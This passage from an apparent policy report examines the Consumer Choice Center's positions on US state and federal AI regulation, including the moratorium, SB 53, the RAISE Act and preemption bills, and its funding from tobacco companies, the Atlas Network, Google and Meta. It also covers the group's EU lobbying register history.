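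The number of bills is a weak measure of the burden on companies. CCC's statements give the number of bills introduced, never the number that became law, and many bills fail. The total also includes bills on very different subjects, which in James Czerniawski's examples ranged from AI in elections to discrimination. A law on election adverts would have little effect on a company that makes a drawing app.

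The best-known state laws also differ. Colorado's law regulates AI by sector and use. The Texas law bans social scoring, the capture of biometric data without consent and AI tools that promote self-harm, with fines of up to $10,000, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). CCC called Texas one of the more lenient states, but the moratorium clause that Ossowski quoted would, as written, have stopped Texas from enforcing its law too.

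Ossowski also gave no test for when legislators would "know how" to regulate AI. One way to learn is to let a few states try different rules and compare the results, which a moratorium prevents. Aaronson, by contrast, saw spillover as a reason to pass California's SB 1047. He saw essentially no chance that Congress would act soon, and thought a California law would be enough because almost every major AI company is based in the state or does business there.

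### From the moratorium to the White House framework

In late June 2025 the Senate was close to deciding on the moratorium in President Trump's tax bill. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz had agreed to cut it from ten years to five and to require compliance only from states that wanted a share of $500 million for AI deployment. In *Blackburn-Cruz ‘AI Moratorium’ compromise is a win for tech consumers*, published by the Consumer Choice Center on 30 June, Ossowski praised the deal as protection against California and New York. He asked whether "one-party states with deep blue legislatures" should set rules for the whole country. The next day the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with Republicans as well as Democrats opposing it.

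Czerniawski, who joined CCC that day, called the removal a mistake in *An important new AI battle is just beginning* (Washington Examiner, 2025). Critics had described the moratorium as a gift to Big Tech. He replied that the largest companies gain most from a patchwork of state laws, because they have the lawyers to deal with it and start-ups do not. This is a good argument against laws that apply to every company using AI in hiring, for example, but it works less well against bills like SB 1047, whose thresholds left start-ups out.

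Czerniawski asked Congress for a law that would override state regulation of AI models, set national standards and create a regulatory sandbox. Egle Markeviciute had attacked the EU's sandboxes as "controlled innovation" the year before. The two positions are compatible if an American sandbox would exempt companies from rules they otherwise face, but Czerniawski did not describe how his would work.

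In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and gave roles to the federal communications and trade regulators. The Consumer Choice Center's *American AI Leadership Requires a National Framework* appeared the next day. It put the number of state AI bills in 2025 at more than 1,100, nearly a quarter of them from New York, California, Colorado and Illinois. Czerniawski welcomed the order but called it "ultimately a bridge" and said lawmakers had to finish the job. He was right that the order was not enough, because a president cannot repeal state laws by order.

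In 2026 the White House followed with a National AI Policy Framework, which outlined what a federal standard should contain. The Consumer Choice Center applauded it. Czerniawski said it struck "the right balance" between states' rights, child protection, free speech and other aims, and warned that a few states could bring the consumer AI sector "to a halt". In 2025 Ossowski had wanted to wait until legislators knew how to write national rules, but by 2026 CCC wanted Congress to write them promptly. None of these statements specifies what safety duties, if any, the rules should place on AI developers.

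### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York had by then passed laws on the largest models. Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The bill grew out of a report he commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0. The Assembly's privacy committee described it as narrower than SB 1047, with a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The law also protects whistleblowers.

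New York's RAISE Act followed on 19 December. It requires the largest developers to have safety protocols for severe risks, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). CCC often names California and New York as the worst offenders, but it does not appear to have published a statement on either law.

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that New York's governor wanted to replace the original text of the RAISE Act with wording almost identical to California's SB 53. California's rules thus spread through another state's legislature as well as through companies' product decisions. The copying also reduced the patchwork of state laws. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California for that reason, saying it created "clearer expectations for companies operating across state lines".

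SB 53 did not stop development either. When it was already in force, CCC wrote in its statement on the White House framework that "new consumer AI products are rolling out every day". SB 53 shows that a state can regulate the largest models without the halt that CCC keeps predicting, but it is a much lighter law than the vetoed SB 1047 and cannot show what that bill would have done.

Some safety advocates think SB 53 is too weak to serve as the national rule. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". It quotes the report behind SB 53, which found growing evidence that AI models could help novices with biological and other weapons. These critics think preemption could replace a weak state rule with an equally weak federal one that states could not strengthen.

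### The position in Congress

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had pushed for the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft House bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

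Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) added that the biggest AI labs would face audits twice a year. Unions and consumer advocates objected to the freeze on state laws, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer but that none had reached the floor by mid-September. Senators were meanwhile discussing a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

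Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar said that their negotiations had stalled and that no committee would act before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On 19 November three House members from both parties released an outline for another safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). As of early December Congress had not passed a general preemption law.

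Czerniawski praised Obernolte and Cruz in 2025 for understanding what was at stake. Both have since worked on bills that combine preemption with safety duties that are in some ways stricter than those CCC opposed in California. The California bill, SB 1047, would have required an annual audit from 2028 and would not have let any agency block a model before release.

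## Who funds the group, who its allies are and whether that explains its positions

Lighter AI rules would save the largest developers money, so it matters whether those companies pay for CCC's work. CCC publishes its total income but does not name its donors. Most of what outsiders know about its donors comes from companies that disclosed their own support.

### Income and spending

CCC took in more than $27 million in contributions between 2020 and 2025. Tobacco Tactics collected the yearly totals from CCC's US tax returns. CCC's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 gives the exact sums for 2023 and 2024.

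| Year | Contributions and grants |
|---|---|
| 2020 | just over $1 million |
| 2021 | $4.4 million |
| 2022 | $4.2 million |
| 2023 | $6.0 million |
| 2024 | $6.3 million |
| 2025 | $5.6 million |

The 2024 form has a schedule for donors who gave $5,000 or more, but the public copy shows "restricted" in place of a name, which is legal for a 501(c)(4). CCC also reports its spending on all campaigns as a single $4.4 million item covering growth, "lifestyle choice" and technology, so outsiders can't tell how much it spends on AI.

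Its spending on nicotine is easier to trace. In 2024 CCC paid four contractors more than $100,000 each. One was David Clement, its policy director, and the other three work in nicotine campaigning. Oates Consulting, whose sole director runs two British groups for vapers and users of nicotine pouches, received $521,717. Three Six One, a Brussels consultancy that runs a website for campaigners on these products, received $279,470. Michael Landl, who directs the World Vapers' Alliance, received $120,848. The payments to these three made up about 18 percent of CCC's spending that year. In 2021 CCC paid $2.2 million, equal to half its income, to Red Flag, a lobbying firm that also worked for British American Tobacco.

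The sums CCC declared to the EU in its early years are hard to believe. Its first register entry gave a budget of €3,652,198, and its declared income over the first two years was almost €7.8 million, according to Tobacco Tactics. Yet Students For Liberty reported launching CCC in 2017 with $210,296. According to a Corporate Europe Observatory article that Truthout reprinted, a lobbying consultant asked Fred Roeder about the millions at the Brussels launch, and he replied that the seed money came from Students For Liberty.

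CCC may have reported its parent's accounts instead of its own. The first lobbying costs LobbyFacts showed for CCC covered May 2015 to April 2016, before CCC existed. CCC's income was also only about $1 million in 2020, so several million a year in 2017 and 2018 seems unlikely. This inference rests only on dates and amounts, but it is reason enough not to use the €7.8 million as a measure of CCC's early funding.

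### Three grades of evidence about donors

The best evidence concerns tobacco companies, because several have declared their support. Altria, which owns Philip Morris USA, named CCC in its lists of donations for every year from 2018 to 2024 but did not give amounts. Japan Tobacco International helped pay for CCC's launch in 2017, as Yaël Ossowski confirmed to Corporate Europe Observatory. Since February 2025, Japan Tobacco International and British American Tobacco have stated in their EU register entries that they support CCC, though neither is a member. CCC's website used to acknowledge British American Tobacco's funding for its "tobacco harm reduction advocacy", but the acknowledgement was gone by early 2023. In 2018, CCC also said that Philip Morris International had given it money.

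The Consumer Choice Center says that it has received funding "in the past and currently" from industries including energy, alcohol, airlines, agriculture, chemicals, banking, cryptocurrencies and "digital". It does not name the companies or give amounts or dates. "Digital", the category most relevant to AI, was already on the list in June 2018, but it could mean anything from a small app maker to Google.

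The evidence of a funding link is weakest for Charles Koch, the American industrialist who has financed many libertarian causes. Students For Liberty grew out of a round table at a Koch summer fellowship in 2007. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in 2017 that most of Students For Liberty's income seemed to come from Koch and from think tanks that he and his brother partly funded. Critics call CCC a Koch-linked group because Students For Liberty funded it.

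That chain gets weaker at each step. DeSmog, a news site that investigates opposition to climate policy, says in its profile of CCC that Students For Liberty received "more than $100,000" from Koch's foundation, the Atlas Network and other right-wing funders. That is far from proof that Koch supplied most of the network's income, and neither account documents a payment from him to CCC. The most recent connection is a staff member, James Czerniawski, who used to work for Americans for Prosperity, the main campaign group in Koch's political network.

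### The Atlas Network

The Atlas Network is an American organisation that funds, trains and connects free-market think tanks around the world. Its tie to CCC is better documented than Koch's. The network listed CCC as a partner in its 2018 annual report. LobbyFacts shows that CCC named the network as an affiliation in its EU register entry, and that the name still appeared alongside the accounts for 2020. Tobacco Tactics says that both CCC and Students For Liberty have received money from the network, but gives no sums.

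CCC's partnership with the Atlas Network puts it among organisations that already share its view of regulation. It does not show that anyone at the network tells CCC what to write about AI.

### Removal from the EU register

A 2021 agreement tightened the rules of the EU's lobbying register, requiring non-commercial groups to name every source that provided more than 10 percent of their budget. CCC had last updated its funding information in April 2021. In May 2022 the register's secretariat removed CCC from the register after a quality check.

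CCC kept campaigning after the removal. DeSmog's *US Oil-Linked Pressure Group Attacks EU Green Policies, Breaks Lobbying Rules* (2023) counted almost 50 articles on EU policy since then, along with Facebook adverts against the plan to ban new petrol and diesel cars. A week later, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Complaint regarding influencing activities of the Consumer Choice Center* (2023) asked the EU institutions to investigate CCC's contacts with members of the European Parliament and to make the group take the Parliament's logo off its website.

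DeSmog's headline goes further than the complaint. Corporate Europe Observatory objected that, because registration was voluntary, a group could leave the register and still publish articles, buy adverts and work with politicians. That is a fault in the EU's rules as much as in CCC's conduct. The removal still counts against CCC on openness, because it followed a new requirement to name funders and CCC had not updated its entry. The secretariat later invited CCC to explain itself and apply again, according to Tobacco Tactics, but the next application came from a different company.

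### CCC Europe and its funders

When CCC Europe joined the register in March 2024, it declared that it "does not receive any funding from Consumer Choice Center" and did not plan to. By 2026 it described its funding as separate. According to Tobacco Tactics, which gives no amounts, the group's entry for 2025 lists Google, Meta and CarVertical, a Lithuanian company that sells vehicle histories, as funders. Groups have to name only their larger funders, so these three probably supplied a good part of the budget.

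The two organisations share their officers, though their money may well be separate. CCC declared no related organisation in its 2024 tax return. That answer may be correct, because the form defines related organisations by legal control, but it does not show which organisation Markeviciute is speaking for on a given day.

CCC has set up a nominally independent group before. It founded the World Vapers' Alliance in 2020 and at first presented it as an independent partner. The alliance later acknowledged that CCC had founded it. CCC now says the alliance operates independently, but it paid the alliance's director in 2023, 2024 and 2025. CCC Europe, however, is more open about its donors than CCC has ever been.

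### EU Tech Loop and Euronews

In February 2026 Corporate Europe Observatory's *Addicted to the algorithm* accused CCC of spreading its funders' views through the press. CCC, which it called "a lobby group funded by Google and Meta", had launched EU Tech Loop, whose articles appear on the website of the broadcaster Euronews. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the articles closely echoed "Big Tech talking points" and questioned whether readers could see who was behind them. It treated CCC and CCC Europe as one organisation, although the declared money from Google and Meta went to CCC Europe. The dispute was about the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU law on manipulative and addictive design, rather than the AI Act.

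Under this arrangement, for example, Euronews published Markeviciute's *What do Europeans have to say about the Digital Fairness Act?*, in which she warned that the law could in effect ban the use of personal data for advertising. According to studies she cited, personalised advertising brings European businesses at least €100 billion in extra sales. Euronews stated above the text that the piece came from EU Tech Loop "as part of an agreement with Euronews" and that the opinions were the author's own.

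Neither the notice nor the article mentions CCC Europe, Google or Meta, and Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising. Markeviciute did mention the other side's funding, describing the law's supporters as "publicly funded NGOs" and their surveys as partly publicly funded. A reader would conclude that only the law's supporters had outside funders. American companies were not alone in her position, since she could point to Spotify, Vinted and Ryanair as critics of the law, but Corporate Europe Observatory was right about disclosure.

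The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre invited the companies and associations named in the report to reply. Apple, TikTok, Snap and several trade groups rejected the claims. CCC Europe, Google and Meta did not respond. CCC Europe passed up a chance to explain its agreement with Euronews, though its silence does not show that the claims are true.

The Centre also sought replies to an earlier analysis, in which Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl blamed technology companies for the EU's plans to reopen the AI Act and other digital laws. It approached eight companies and associations, but not CCC Europe. Even CCC's most persistent critics do not seem to have treated it as one of the groups behind the AI omnibus.

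### Allies on AI

CCC makes much the same arguments as other American free-market groups, though it mostly campaigns on AI by itself. It cites Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute and a leading opponent of state AI laws, but it did not sign the June 2024 coalition letter against SB 1047 or the 2025 letter against New York's RAISE Act.

CCC's coalition work has been on nicotine. In October 2021 it signed a joint letter asking the Biden administration to recognise "tobacco harm reduction" at the World Health Organization. A senior fellow of R Street spoke at CCC's 2022 event against a ban on menthol cigarettes. CCC and R Street are also linked through Young Voices, an agency that places articles by libertarian writers and whose board includes people from both groups and the Atlas Network.

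CCC's early partners in Europe were the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, and Epicenter, a group of think tanks the institute helped set up. The institute told DeSmog in 2017 that it had "no formal relationship" with CCC, though staff spoke at each other's events. These contacts make a shared outlook on AI unsurprising, but they do not amount to a joint campaign on it.

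### Does the money explain the views?

CCC says that funders have no influence on what it publishes and that it will not change direction "just because someone offers us money to do so". In an earlier version of its code of ethics, it also said that supporters saw articles and videos only when the public did. Tobacco Tactics could no longer find the code on CCC's website in August 2026.

CCC also refuses government money, and its 2024 tax return shows no government grants. It says this makes it more independent than publicly funded groups. BEUC does accept EU funds, and the objection is fair, because a group that depends on the European Commission might hesitate to criticise it. But BEUC publicly attacked the Commission's omnibus proposals while taking EU money. CCC's published positions on AI offer no comparable evidence of independence, because they include little that Google or Meta would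 be likely to oppose. Its defence of open-source models against SB 1047 suited Meta, which was giving away its own models at the time. Czerniawski did argue that a patchwork of state laws helps the largest companies, which would mean that preemption works against them, but those companies have themselves complained about the patchwork.

It is no easier to tell whether funding explains CCC's older campaigns. The group has attacked protectionism in aviation, and airlines are among its funders. That position would hurt a protected national carrier but help a low-cost rival, so without the airlines' names, it is impossible to tell whether it serves the funders' interests.

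The dates help a little more in judging whether funding explains the group's positions. The Consumer Choice Center published its statement on the AI Act six weeks before CCC Europe joined the register, and Ossowski attacked SB 1047 in July 2024. The declared money from Google and Meta is for 2025, so it cannot have produced those positions, though it may have helped to keep them going. CCC's hostility to regulation is older still and matches the careers of the people who run it. But unnamed "digital" companies were funding CCC by 2018, years before it said anything about AI laws, so the dates cannot rule out their influence. Nor can the dates show whether tobacco money shaped its positions, because Japan Tobacco International was already funding CCC when it launched.

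The same argument has gone on for years over other think tanks. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank with funding from several large technology companies, told SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of multinationals, that doubts about its independence were "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense". It said it would have reached the same conclusions without the money. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* largely accepts this, but argues that even if each group believes what it writes, companies choose to fund the groups whose beliefs suit them, and this makes those groups louder than their opponents.

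This account fits CCC better than the idea that donors buy its opinions. CCC describes its method similarly on its website, where it says it will "pick select pressing issues, secure funding, and run larger awareness campaigns". Its 2017 register entry offered to "disseminate your industry's threats for Consumer Choice" to the media. This evidence suggests that donors have a large say in which of CCC's opinions become campaigns. Nicotine companies gave money, and CCC produced vapers' groups, websites and events. CCC has produced little visible work on AI so far, but CCC Europe concentrates on digital policy, and two of its three declared funders are among the largest AI developers.

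### Speaking for consumers

CCC says that it works for "tens of thousands of our members". In its 2024 tax return, it said that it had no members and reported no membership dues. On the form, "members" means people with formal rights in the organisation, and CCC may book supporters' payments as gifts. Both statements can therefore be true, but supporters have no vote on what CCC says about AI.

If CCC's mandate does not come from its members, there is little evidence in polls on AI that it comes from public opinion. Roeder describes a "silent majority" of confident consumers, but surveys have repeatedly found more Americans concerned than excited about the technology. Enthusiasm is also lower in the West, where CCC does most of its work on AI, than in much of Asia.

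These attitudes do not amount to support for SB 1047 or for the AI Act's high-risk duties. Someone can worry about AI and still resent waiting a year for a new phone feature. CCC commissions its own polls and could ask people how much delay or extra cost they would accept for safer AI.
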